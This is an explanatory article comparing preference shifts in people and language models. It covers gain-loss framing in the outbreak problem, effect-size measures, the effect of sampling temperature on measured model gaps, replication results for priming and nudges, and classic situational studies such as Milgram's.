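# How far preferences shift in humans and in language models, and in what pattern

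## What a preference shift is and how its size is measured

A preference shift is a change in which option a chooser picks even though the options have stayed the same. For decades, psychologists have produced such shifts in people by rewording a question, giving them a cue beforehand or changing the circumstances in which they decide. More recently, researchers have run similar tests on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and found that rewording changes their answers too. The two sets of results are hard to compare directly because a percentage from a group of people doesn't measure the same thing as a percentage from repeated runs of one program.

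The standard example comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked 152 people to imagine an outbreak that would kill 600, and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 people read the same story with the programmes described by deaths. Under one, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the certain option.

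A preference is a disposition to choose one option over another. In a language model, the word refers to the pattern in repeated choices or statements and does not imply that the model feels anything. Description invariance is the requirement that two descriptions of the same options yield the same choice. A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same outcomes differently, here as lives saved or lives lost, and it violates description invariance.

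Description invariance is about the hardest principle of the standard theory of rational choice to give up. In a later paper, *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman set out four such principles and noted that theorists had abandoned some to fit the data, while invariance was so basic that most theories assumed it without stating it. In their version, a person who would agree on reflection that two descriptions present the same problem should choose the same way in both, even without reflecting. Most readers, though perhaps not all, would agree that the two wordings of the outbreak problem are equivalent. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, point out that the first wording gives only the number saved, while the second states that 400 will die.

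One explanation for why choices depend on the description is that few people have an existing ranking of epidemic programmes. Their preference is constructed, meaning that they form it while answering the question, partly from its wording. Tversky and Kahneman observe that invariance would hold if people first translated every problem into one standard form, as the eye does when it sees a tilted white disc in dim light as round and white. People do not do this with choices unless prompted. Constructed preferences can still be quite regular, since many people may form theirs in the same way from the same cues.

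Besides wording, priming and situational manipulations can trigger preference shifts. Priming exposes someone to a cue that the experimenter expects to influence a later, unrelated judgment or act. A situational manipulation changes a person's circumstances, for instance by adding time pressure or an authority's orders, to see whether their behaviour changes. Such results are used to support situationism, the view that situations explain behaviour better than stable character traits do.

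### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. It then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly sampling favours high-scoring tokens. The probability of a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T). At T = 1, sampling uses the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures make the highest-scoring token more likely, and close to zero it is picked almost every time.

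Temperature therefore affects the size of a measured shift. Suppose a model gives the sure option a 60% probability under one wording and 40% under the other. At temperature 1, its choices differ by 20 percentage points. For the same model and options, the probabilities become 69% and 31% at temperature 0.5, a difference of 38 points, and the difference approaches 100 points as temperature nears zero. Surveys of people have no equivalent setting. Chandramouli and Gernand ran their models at 1.0 so that repeated runs could differ, and they note that decision-support tools often run at lower temperatures.

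A model's answer also depends on the rest of the text it receives. Developers usually place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's question. It can assign a persona, the character the model speaks as. Without an assigned persona, the model speaks as its default assistant. Format sensitivity is a change in the model's answer caused by features irrelevant to the question, such as option letters, order or spacing. On every run, Chandramouli and Gernand randomised whether the safe option appeared as A or B, so that format sensitivity would not be mistaken for a framing effect.

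A conversational model answers directly, while a reasoning model is trained to work through a problem first. This working is sampled text, so two runs of a reasoning model can reach their answers through different reasoning. When a study covers many options, researchers often summarise the results as a fitted utility, which gives each option a score. The scores are chosen to best predict the model's pairwise choices.

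### Groups, persons and repeated runs

The usual measure of a shift is the choice gap, the difference in percentage points between how often choosers pick an option under two versions of a question. For the 1981 outbreak problem, the gap is 72 minus 22, or 50 points. Later experiments mostly found smaller gaps. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) cites a pooled analysis of more than 40 studies of similar problems, in which 63% chose the sure option under gain wording and 41% under loss wording, a gap of 22 points.

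The size of a gap alone doesn't show whether the majority choice changed. In an invented experiment from Kühberger, 10 of 30 people take the sure option under gain wording and 3 of 30 under loss wording. The gap is 23 points, slightly more than in the pooled studies, yet most people gamble under both wordings. There is a framing effect if the two groups are tested against each other, but not if the gain group is tested against an even split, because most of that group chose the gamble instead of the predicted sure option. The gap should therefore always be reported with both percentages.

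In a design with separate groups, each person sees only one wording, so a 22-point gap does not mean that 22% of people changed their minds. Specialists make similar mistakes. In discussing the 1981 result, which he rounds to 75% choosing the sure gain and 75% choosing the risky loss, Kühberger writes that these participants showed the effect and the remaining quarter did not. But the share who showed the effect could be anywhere from half to three quarters.

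If everyone answered both wordings, with no memory of the first when answering the second, each person would be one of four types. They would choose the sure option both times, the gamble both times, the sure option under gain wording and the gamble under loss wording (the predicted flip), or the reverse (the opposite flip). The 63% who choose the sure option under gain wording must be those who choose it both times plus the predicted flippers. The 41% who choose it under loss wording must be those who choose it both times plus the opposite flippers. The predicted flippers therefore exceed the opposite flippers by 22 percentage points. Many mixes of the four types fit these percentages, and the table shows three of them, in percent.

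| Population | Sure both times | Predicted flip | Opposite flip | Gamble both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody flips the opposite way | 41 | 22 | 0 | 37 |
| The two answers are unrelated | 26 | 37 | 15 | 22 |
| As many as possible flip the opposite way | 4 | 59 | 37 | 0 |

All three populations would produce the same experiment, 63% in one group and 41% in the other. The share of predicted flippers can lie anywhere from 22% to 59%. In general, if p₁ is the proportion choosing the sure option under gain wording and p₂ the proportion under loss wording, then

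max(0, p₁ − p₂) ≤ share of predicted flippers ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₂).

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) derives this range for any cause and effect with two values each, and shows that the range cannot be narrowed without further assumptions. A larger sample does not help, since it only makes the estimates of p₁ and p₂ more precise. If we assume monotonicity, meaning that the cause never pushes anyone the opposite way, the share of flippers equals the gap.

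Monotonicity probably doesn't hold strictly for framing, because people are somewhat inconsistent even when nothing changes. In *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, an experiment on gambling choices, participants saw the same pairs of bets twice and switched their choice on 21% of the pairs. People this inconsistent will sometimes flip against the prediction, which pushes the share of predicted flips above 22%. But some of those predicted flips would have happened without any rewording.

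The middle row of the table assumes that people's answers to the two wordings are unrelated, which is also a strong assumption. *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials*, which applies the same range to medical treatments, calls independence almost always unrealistic. One would expect a cautious person to be cautious under both wordings. But the link between answers can be weak. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices together, one about gains and one about losses. 84% took the sure gain, and 87% gambled to avoid the sure loss. Those figures alone imply that between 71% and 84% did both. The actual share was 73%, which is what unrelated answers would give (0.84 × 0.87). The choices were two different problems rather than one problem reworded, so the result does not carry over to framing, but it does show how much one learns by asking the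 same people both questions.

Counting flips in either direction widens the range. For the 63% and 41%, it runs from 22% to 96%. Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang, in *Are you an exception to your favorite decision theory*, make this count for a set of classic results on risky choice, including the Allais paradox, in which the popular answers to two problems together contradict the standard theory of rational choice. With 82% giving the popular answer to one problem and 83% to the other, between 65% and 99% of people must show the inconsistency, so even the lower end is a majority. For weaker effects, the lower end falls well below half. Regenwetter and Robinson (2017) argue in *The construct-behavior gap in behavioral decision research* that replication doesn't solve this problem, because the repeated result still describes only the group. A group's pooled preferences may not even resemble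 those of any member, a point that Chen, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2021) describe as more than a century old.

The reversal rate is the share of choices that flip when the same person or model sees the same options again, either unchanged or in another version. *People With Autism Spectrum Conditions Make More Consistent Decisions* shows how to record it properly. Participants chose twice from each pair of products, with a third, decoy product favouring a different member of the pair each time. The researchers separately counted the people who chose the same product twice, those who switched in the direction of the decoy, those who switched against it and those who took the decoy. These counts cannot be obtained by showing each version to a separate group. To tell how many of the reversals were caused by the decoy or the wording, one also needs the reversal rate when the same choice is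 repeated unchanged.

With a model, the experimenter instead observes a change in one system's answer probabilities. Chandramouli and Gernand ran GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, 120 times under each wording, and it took the sure option in 100% of gain-worded runs and 38% of loss-worded runs, a gap of 62 points. Every run was a new conversation, so the design made the answers independent, which no longer had to be a doubtful assumption. The chance that a random gain-worded run and a random loss-worded run show the predicted flip is 1.00 × 0.62, or 62%. But if the model's probability of taking the sure option is 38% in every loss-worded run, the chance that two of those runs disagree is 2 × 0.38 × 0.62, or 47%, so much of what would look like a change of mind is random variation.

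The condition "if the probability is 38% throughout" matters because the 120 runs cover four scenarios with 30 runs each. A model that almost always took the sure option in some scenarios and almost never in others could produce the same average while hardly ever contradicting itself within a scenario. Averaging over scenarios therefore raises the same problem as averaging over people.

The 62-point shift for GPT-4.1 comes from one model, while the 22-point shift for humans is an average over a group. Running the model 120 times is like asking one person the same question 120 times if they forgot each answer. Under the first row of the table, 22% of people move all the way from the sure option to the gamble, a shift of 100 points each, and the rest do not move at all. The people who move shift further than GPT-4.1, so the two figures don't show that the model is about three times as suggestible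 as a human being.

### Standardised effect sizes

Studies often report shifts on a standardised scale, so that results from different tasks can sit in one table. For two proportions the common measure is Cohen's h:

h = 2·arcsin√p₁ − 2·arcsin√p₂,

with the angles in radians. For 63% and 41% this gives 1.834 − 1.390, or about 0.44. For GPT-4.1 at 100% and 38% it gives 3.142 − 1.328, or about 1.81. The original outbreak experiment, at 72% and 22%, comes out at about 1.05. Jacob Cohen, the statistician behind the measure, suggested 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as rough marks for small, medium and large effects, and advised researchers to prefer standards from their own field where these exist.

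The arcsine stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a move from 90% to 100% has an h of 0.64, compared with 0.20 for a move from 50% to 60%. GPT-4.1's h of 1.81 is partly due to this stretching, since the same 62-point gap centred on 50%, from 81% to 19%, has an h of 1.34. The stretching also makes h sensitive to small errors in a rate near 100%. A model whose true rate was 97.5% would still have about a 5% chance of giving the sure answer in all 120 runs. Using 97.5% instead of 100% lowers GPT-4.1's h from 1.81 to 1.50, although the gap narrows by only 2.5 points.

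Cohen's d measures the difference between two averages, such as mean ratings on a scale. It divides that difference by the standard deviation, the typical distance of a single observation from its group's mean. In a study of people, each observation is a person, so a d of 0.4 means the shift is 0.4 times the typical distance between a person and the group's mean. In a study of one model, the observations are usually repeated runs, and the standard deviation reflects only sampling noise.

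If people rate a policy at 60 out of 100 on average under one wording and 50 under another, with a standard deviation of 25, Cohen's d is 0.4. If a model's ratings average 60 and 58, with a standard deviation of 1 across runs, d is 2. The model's shift is a fifth as large as the people's, but its d is five times as large. Lowering the temperature would reduce the variation between runs and raise d further. In the extreme case, a model that always takes the sure option under one wording and always gambles under the other has no variation within either wording, so d has no finite value. Cohen's h cannot exceed π, about 3.14, but a lower temperature can push it towards that limit by driving the proportions to 100% and 0%.

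Statistical significance has a similar weakness, because a model can easily be run enough times to make a trivial gap significant. Chandramouli and Gernand therefore set a threshold of 10 points for a gap that matters in practice. They also warn that their error margins mainly reflect variation between repeated runs of the same prompts, not uncertainty about new scenarios. The uncertainty about new scenarios can be much larger. When they paraphrased their scenarios without changing the numbers or the gain or loss wording, the measured gap varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A standardised effect computed from repeated runs of one prompt omits this variation. For comparisons with people, raw percentages under several paraphrases, with the temperature stated, are more informative than d or h.

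Preference shifts would differ in degree between people and models if changing the wording, the cue or the role moved the choices of one further than those of the other. They would differ in kind if the shifts had a different structure, which includes what triggers them, which direction they take, how regular they are, and what stays unchanged despite them.

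## Experiments that shift people's choices: framing, priming and situations

Some experimental manipulations shift nearly everyone's answers, while others, including a few famous ones, have no measurable effect when other laboratories repeat the experiments. Gain-loss framing has an intermediate effect, and few findings in psychology have been replicated as often.

### How large the framing effect is

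A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies. Kühberger published the first large meta-analysis of framing in 1998, covering more than 100 studies and about 30,000 participants, and found a Cohen's d of 0.31. In 2018 he and Steiger extended it and corrected for publication bias, which arises when studies without significant results stay unpublished. Such corrections usually lower an estimate, but the corrected estimate was 0.52, and Kühberger concludes that framing research doesn't suffer from publication bias. Part of the increase may be due to extending the analysis rather than to the correction.

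Large replication projects are better evidence, because they count every result whether or not it is significant. In the 2014 Many Labs project, reported in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues gave the same short experiments to 6,344 people in 36 samples. The outbreak problem produced a d of 0.60, about half the original 1.13. Kühberger translates 0.60 into a 28-point rise, from 36% to 64%, in the share choosing an option. The effect was significant in the predicted direction in 86% of the samples and in the opposite direction in none. It varied between samples no more than chance would produce, and did not detectably differ between online and laboratory participants or between the United States and elsewhere.

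Most framing experiments reuse the original story, often including the 600 lives and the one-in-three chance. In 2022 the psychologist Michael DeKay and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on such details by running a metastudy, a large set of small experiments that each combine the details differently. As Kühberger describes it, the stakes were human lives, animals, crops or money, in amounts from a tenth of the usual figure to ten times as much. The researchers used 13 probabilities, expressed as fractions, percentages or words, and varied the order and layout of the options. The average gap was about 26 points, and the effect persisted across almost all of these variations.

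For the standard problem, a gap of roughly 22 to 28 points is a fair expectation. Other designs can produce much weaker or stronger effects. Steiger and Kühberger found effect sizes (d) from 0.16 to 0.91, depending on features such as how the experimenters manipulated risk and whether each person saw one wording or both.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers posed the outbreak problem to people living through an outbreak. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed answers that 88,181 people in 47 countries gave between March and May 2020. They report that the effect was larger than in Many Labs, and that it was larger among people who felt more stressed or more worried about the virus. The increase was probably modest, since another analysis of the same survey, which Kühberger cites, found a Cohen's h of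 0.61. The survey recruited through social media, so its participants may have differed from those in Many Labs in ways unrelated to the pandemic.

Attempts to find out who is most susceptible to framing have had little success. In *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*, Mandel and Kapler (2018) measured whether 190 students and 316 online workers enjoyed effortful thinking, felt comfortable with numbers, considered opposing evidence and resisted tempting wrong answers. None of these measures predicted who would choose in line with the frame. Samples of this size could miss a weak relationship, but Kühberger's wider review also finds no consistent link with thinking style and at most small differences by age. Making people think harder about the choice seems to matter more. In one experiment that Mandel and Kapler cite, the framing effect disappeared when participants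 had to justify their choice in writing.

### Other ways of framing the same gamble

The 1981 article by Tversky and Kahneman also describes reversals that don't depend on swapping lives saved for lives lost. In one, 85 people considered a two-stage game that had a 75% chance of ending after the first stage with no prize. They had to choose in advance between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45 if they reached the second stage, and 74% chose the $30. Another 81 people chose directly between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, the same overall odds as in the two-stage game, and only 42% chose the $30. The researchers told each group that one participant in ten, picked at random, would play for real money.

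The gap of 32 points is larger than most later experiments have found for the outbreak problem. Tversky and Kahneman attribute it to people evaluating the two-stage game as if they had already reached the second stage. The $30 then looks certain, although there is a 75% chance they will never be offered it.

An even larger shift comes from the paired choices in which 73% of people took a sure gain of $240 and gambled on the loss, accepting a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices, which only 3% made, give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether the player wins or loses. When Tversky and Kahneman offered the two combined options to another 86 people, all 86 took the better one.

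The 73% failed to combine the two choices, and presumably most would have changed their answers if someone had shown them the sums, so it would be odd to say they preferred to be $10 worse off. In the outbreak problem, people can often see that the two wordings are equivalent and still feel drawn to different answers, so it is less clear which answer expresses what they want.

Real money does not remove these effects, though the amount can matter. Tversky and Kahneman found a similar pattern in a modified version of the paired choices with real payoffs. Kühberger and two colleagues later compared real and hypothetical payoffs in a gain-loss framing task. They found the usual effect with larger sums, but with small sums people tended to gamble under either frame.

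### Prospect theory and the information in a frame

The best-known explanation of framing is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. It assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional unit matters less than the one before. The difference between gaining $10 and $20 feels greater than the difference between gaining $110 and $120, and the same holds for losses. In a later version of the theory, the value of an outcome x is

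v(x) = x^0.88 for gains and v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses.

The exponent 0.88 and the multiplier 2.25 are typical values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992. If the wording leads people to take 600 deaths as the reference point, saving 200 lives is a gain worth (200/600)^0.88, or about 38%, of the value of saving all 600. If people weight probabilities at face value, a one-in-three chance of saving everyone is worth only 33% of the value of saving all 600, so they should prefer the sure option. If the reference point is instead that nobody dies, the sure option is a loss of 400 lives, which is about 70% as bad as losing all 600. A two-in-three chance of losing everyone is only 67% as bad, so they should prefer the gamble.

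The prediction comes from the curvature of the value function. The multiplier 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency for losses to weigh more than equal gains. It doesn't change the prediction, because under loss wording it multiplies both options equally. Prospect theory also assumes that people underweight moderate and high probabilities, which makes the gamble less attractive under gain wording and more attractive under loss wording.

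The theory predicts the direction of the shift but not its size. Taken literally, it implies that everyone with these values takes the sure option under one wording and the gamble under the other. Kühberger points out that the theory has no account of error, so it cannot explain why a substantial minority choose against the prediction. It is also hard to apply to framing effects that involve no risk, such as when people judge ground beef differently depending on whether it is labelled 80% lean or 20% fat.

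A rival explanation is that the framing effect depends on what the descriptions leave out. Each wording of the outbreak problem gives both possible outcomes of the gamble but only half of the sure option's outcome. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) varied which outcomes people read about. His 1,697 American participants each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, either all worded as gains or all worded as losses. The table shows eight of the 18 versions, using the numbers from the outbreak problem for simplicity.

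| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, standard | 200 saved | 1/3 chance 600 saved, 2/3 chance none saved | 23.8% |
| Loss, standard | 400 die | 1/3 chance none die, 2/3 chance 600 die | 47.5% |
| Gain, complete | 200 saved, 400 not saved | 1/3 chance 600 saved, 2/3 chance none saved | 25.0% |
| Loss, complete | 200 do not die, 400 die | 1/3 chance none die, 2/3 chance 600 die | 34.9% |
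| Gain, favouring the sure option | 200 saved | 2/3 chance none saved | 11.3% |
| Gain, favouring the gamble | 400 not saved | 1/3 chance 600 saved | 62.0% |
| Loss, favouring the sure option | 200 do not die | 2/3 chance 600 die | 20.7% |
| Loss, favouring the gamble | 400 die | 1/3 chance none die | 82.3% |

The standard descriptions produced a gap of 23.7 points, in line with earlier work. Slightly more than half the answers favoured the sure option even under loss wording, so the majority choice didn't change. With complete descriptions, the gap fell to about 10 points. Most earlier studies had found no effect with complete descriptions, but they usually had fewer than 100 people in that comparison. DeKay had 477, and he and Dou had found the same effect in an earlier experiment.

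Leaving out selected facts had a much larger effect. Within gain wording alone, which never mentioned dying, the share choosing the gamble ranged from 11% to 62%, depending on which halves of the two descriptions people saw. Omissions can also reverse the usual effect. When gain wording gave the bad side of the sure option and the good side of the gamble, people gambled far more often than when loss wording did the opposite. A good part of the gain-loss framing effect may therefore come from telling people different halves of the facts.

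People may also read an incomplete description such as "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be saved, which would make the sure option better than the gamble on average. Mandel and Kapler describe an earlier experiment in which Mandel asked participants how they understood the numbers. Those who read them as "at least" showed the usual framing effect, those who read them as exact did not, and the few who read them as "at most" showed the reverse. For the first group, the two wordings described different options, so their choices did not violate description invariance. But Mandel didn't assign these readings at random, and people who read the numbers as exact may differ in other ways. This ambiguity also can't explain the 10 points that remained in DeKay's experiment when people read complete descriptions.

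A frame can also hint at what the speaker thinks. In studies discussed by Kühberger, Sher and McKenzie argue that speakers tend to describe something by a quality that exceeds what they expected. Someone who calls a glass half full probably expected it to be emptier. If officials say that a programme will save 200 people, listeners may infer that this is more than expected and that the officials favour the programme. Participants in an experiment don't know that the wording is random and carries no such hint, and using the hint would be sensible in ordinary conversation.

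Hints in a speaker's wording cannot fully explain framing effects, because animals also show something like them. Marsh and Kacelnik trained starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven, then let them choose between a sure four pellets and an even chance of two or six. All the options were gains for birds expecting one pellet and losses for birds expecting seven. According to Kühberger, the birds' choices shifted in a way comparable to people's. This result fits prospect theory's idea of a reference point and does not depend on a speaker's intentions. But the birds' expectations came from experience, so the result does not show that they would respond differently to two descriptions of the same thing.

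DeKay compared several theories with his full set of results. The model that fit best overall assumes that people add up how good and bad the descriptions sound, and that "400 will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved". It was the only model he tested that also accounted for the effect with complete descriptions. The good fit is less impressive because he had not planned this version in advance and it has an extra adjustable number. However, it outperformed almost all the other models on the data from his earlier experiment, even with that number fixed at the value from the later one.

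### Framing attitudes and framing conduct

Psychologists also reframe objects, messages and moral questions, with less uniform results. Attribute framing describes one quality of a thing in positive or negative terms, such as beef by its lean or fat content. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of 25 studies on food that found an overall d of 0.47, with 0.82 for attitudes towards the food and 0.05 for intentions. People in these studies thought better of the food that sounded healthier, but they were hardly more inclined to buy or eat it.

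Goal framing presents an action through the benefits of doing it or the losses from not doing it, as in a leaflet on cancer screening. Its effects are close to zero. Kühberger reports differences of about d = 0.10 in how persuasive and engaging people found the two kinds of message. In a review of sustainable consumption, positive wording worked better in 12 studies and negative wording in 10. A meta-analysis of 24 randomised trials on cancer found that messages about losses led to some short-term improvement in detection behaviour but had no effect on attitudes or intentions. Rewording a health leaflet will probably change behaviour by much less than the 25 points found in the outbreak problem.

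Moral judgments shift about as much as risky choices do. McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found a framing effect of d = 0.50 where separate groups read the positive and negative wordings. This literature shows signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller.

In politics, too, framing affects opinions more than actions. According to a summary by PoliSciData, *Real, but Limited*, a meta-analysis in the *British Journal of Political Science*, found medium-sized effects of framing on attitudes and emotions and a negligible effect on political behaviour. Many political frames change which considerations people attend to. For example, aid to the poor can be called a humanitarian duty or a spending problem. Someone who changes their mind after hearing a new consideration hasn't violated description invariance. Researchers call this emphasis framing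 and distinguish it from equivalency framing, which rewords the same facts, as in the outbreak problem. Kühberger cites a count of 380 papers in which about 60% studied emphasis framing and about 20% equivalency framing, so general claims about "framing effects" often concern changes in content.

In the pandemic survey, Rachev and colleagues found no relation between the framing effect and how much people said they complied with safety measures. This is weak evidence about public health campaigns, because the experiment reworded an imaginary choice between programmes, not the safety advice. But the result gives some reason to doubt that the shift on an imaginary problem carries over to everyday behaviour.

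### Anchoring and priming

Many Labs tested framing and a dozen other effects on the same participants, so the effects can be compared unusually directly. The table gives most of its experimental results. The replication figures weight each participant equally.

| What differed between the groups | What people then judged | Original d | Replication d |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number far too low or far too high | US births per day | 0.93 | 2.42 |
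| A number far too low or far too high | Distance from San Francisco to New York | 0.93 | 1.17 |
| Lives saved or lives lost | Choice of disease programme | 1.13 | 0.60 |
| Answer options with low or high frequencies | Own television viewing | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Quotation credited to a liked or disliked person | Agreement with it | not available | 0.32 |
| Order of two questions on foreign reporters | Support for admitting them | 0.16 | 0.30 |
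| Ticket paid for or free | Likelihood of going to a match in the cold | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Imagined meeting with a member of another group | Willingness to meet such people | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| American flag in photographs, or no flag | Political views | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Faint picture of banknotes, or a blurred one | Support for the existing social system | 0.80 | −0.02 |

The top two rows show anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen. The project tested it with four quantities, and all four gave a significant result in each of the 36 samples. The original d of 0.93 isn't quite comparable with the replication effects, because it is an average over 15 questions in a differently designed experiment. The replication effects are two to four times as large as the framing effect, but anchoring in these tasks changes people's beliefs about facts, such as the number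 of births, rather than their preferences.

Klein and colleagues also report an effect of d = 1.96 for asking whether a country should "allow" or "forbid" speeches against democracy. In the original 1941 survey, 62% would not allow such speeches but only 46% would forbid them, a gap of 16 points. The test statistic in the replication implies a gap of roughly 70 points. It is hard to believe that, for instance, only 15% of people would allow the speeches but 85% would not forbid them. A gap this large could result from comparing "yes" answers to the two questions without reversing one of them, since people who tolerate such speeches answer yes to one and no to the other. The figure deserves little weight until someone rules out this error.

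The bottom two rows are priming experiments. In the flag study, participants estimated the time of day at which four photographs had been taken, and for one group, two of the photographs contained an American flag. All participants then answered eight questions on issues such as abortion and gun control. In the original experiment, those who had seen the flags gave more conservative answers. In the money study, participants filled in a form with a faint picture of $100 bills behind it, which in the original experiment led them to express more support for the existing social system. Neither effect reappeared when the experiments were repeated with thousands of participants.

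To make the replications fair, the laboratories used pictures supplied by the original researchers and tested conditions under which the flag researchers suggested their effect might be stronger, such as identifying strongly as American. None of these conditions made a reliable difference. Klein and colleagues also looked separately at people who did the priming task first, in case the other experiments had interfered, and again found no effect. The original estimates were imprecise. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.99 for the flag effect and from 0.05 to 1.54 for the money effect, so the data were compatible with either almost no effect or a very large one.

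In an older priming study, *Automaticity of Social Behavior* (1996), Bargh, Chen and Burrows had students unscramble sentences. Those whose sentences contained words associated with old age walked more slowly down the corridor when they left. Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Behavioral Priming: It's All in the Mind, but Whose Mind?* (2012), timing participants with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch, and found no slowing. In a second experiment, they led some experimenters to expect slow walking and others to expect fast walking. Participants who had read the words walked more slowly only when the experimenter expected it. The experimenters may have unintentionally revealed what they expected, which would be a different situational influence from the one the original study claimed.

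Some kinds of priming are reliable despite these failures. For example, reading "doctor" reliably helps people recognise "nurse" a moment later. The doubtful claim is that a faint cue changes political views or unrelated behaviour. In *From Primed Concepts to Action* (2016), Weingarten and colleagues pooled experiments that primed people with words and then observed their behaviour, and found a small to moderate positive effect on average. But a meta-analysis of published experiments can overstate an effect if successful experiments are more likely to be published. When a large replication disagrees with a pool of smaller published studies, the replication is generally the better guide to the particular effect it tested.

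Across all the Many Labs experiments, the size of the result depended mainly on which effect was being tested, which accounted for about 75% of the variation. Differences between samples accounted for about half a percent. Most participants came from rich Western countries, and the project chose simple tasks that run in a web browser, so these figures are weak evidence about more complicated experiments or very different societies. Within those limits, people respond strongly to some changes in a question and not at all to others, so an average over all such changes would describe very few of them.

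### Nudges

A nudge steers people by changing how they encounter a choice, without forbidding any option or changing prices much. Examples include enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out, sending reminders, and putting fruit at eye level in a canteen. A 2022 meta-analysis of nudges by Mertens and colleagues covered 447 effect sizes from 212 publications and found an average d of 0.43, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). That average would fall between the gain-loss framing effect and the effects of question order and sunk costs in Many Labs.

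Much of this average may come from selective publication. In their reply, *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias* (2022), Maier and colleagues statistically corrected the same data for this and found that little or none of the average effect remained. Some individual nudges could still work, because the effects varied widely.

In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos avoided the need to correct for selective publication by obtaining the complete records of two organisations that run nudge trials for American government agencies, including unpublished trials. They compared these with nudge trials in academic journals. The government trials produced much smaller effects on average, though still clearly above zero, and DellaVigna and Linos attributed most of the difference to selective publication in the journals. The two sets of trials also differed in other ways,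 such as how intensive the nudges could be, so some of the academic effects may really have been larger. The government figures are the more realistic forecast for someone planning a new programme.

A nudge can work without changing anyone's preference. An employee who ends up in the default pension plan may never have compared it with the alternatives, and a reminder helps people do what they already wanted to do. Opt-out enrolment also changes the effort each option takes, so the options aren't strictly the same before and after. In the outbreak problem, by contrast, picking the gamble takes the same effort under either wording.

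### Situations that change what people do

The classic experiments on situations go further and change the circumstances in which people act. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram told participants that they were helping with research on learning. Each time another person gave a wrong answer, participants had to press a switch that supposedly gave that person a stronger electric shock. The other person was an accomplice and received no shocks. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter calmly told them to continue. In this version, most participants went on to the highest switch, well past those labelled "danger".

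In later versions of Milgram's experiment, far fewer people obeyed to the end when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, or when two apparent fellow participants refused to go on. Ethical rules now prevent an exact repetition, but Jerry Burger stopped the procedure early in *Replicating Milgram* (2009) and found that a broadly similar share of people were willing to continue. Obedience in this setting has therefore replicated better than most social priming effects. Its interpretation is less settled, because some participants may have suspected the shocks weren't real.

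Milgram's result shows most clearly why a change in behaviour isn't the same as a change in preference. Many participants sweated, trembled or protested while they continued giving shocks. They seem to have still wanted to stop, but the experimenter's authority made stopping hard. Someone who looked only at which switches they pressed might wrongly conclude that they preferred to give the shocks.

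In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), Darley and Batson sent students at a theological seminary to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. The students had been told that they were late, just on time or had a few minutes to spare. Those in a hurry were much less likely to help. Half of the students were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger, but this did not significantly affect whether they helped.

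The study involved only a few dozen students, so the finding about the parable is weak evidence that the topic made no difference at all. The effect of hurry can be explained without a change in priorities. Late students also had an obligation to the people waiting for the talk, and some may have hurried past without taking in what they saw. A person with the same priorities on both occasions can help when they have time but not when they are late, because stopping would keep others waiting longer.

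*Effect of Feeling Good on Helping* (Isen and Levin, 1972) would be the most troubling of the three classic situation studies if its result were true, but it has the weakest support. The experimenters left a coin in the return slot of some public telephones. When each caller came out, a woman dropped a folder of papers nearby. Nearly everyone who had found a coin helped her pick them up, and almost nobody else did. Philosophers have often cited this study as proof that trivial circumstances govern kindness, because a small coin is no reason to help a stranger. But the sample was tiny, and when Blevins and Murphy (1974) and Weyant and Clark (1977) repeated the experiment, they found no such difference.

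To compare the effects of situations and personality, psychologists usually convert both to a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two things are unrelated. For an experiment with two equal groups, r = d/√(d² + 4). On this scale, the framing effect in Many Labs is about 0.29, anchoring ranges from about 0.51 to 0.77, the uncorrected average for nudges is about 0.21, and message framing is about 0.05.

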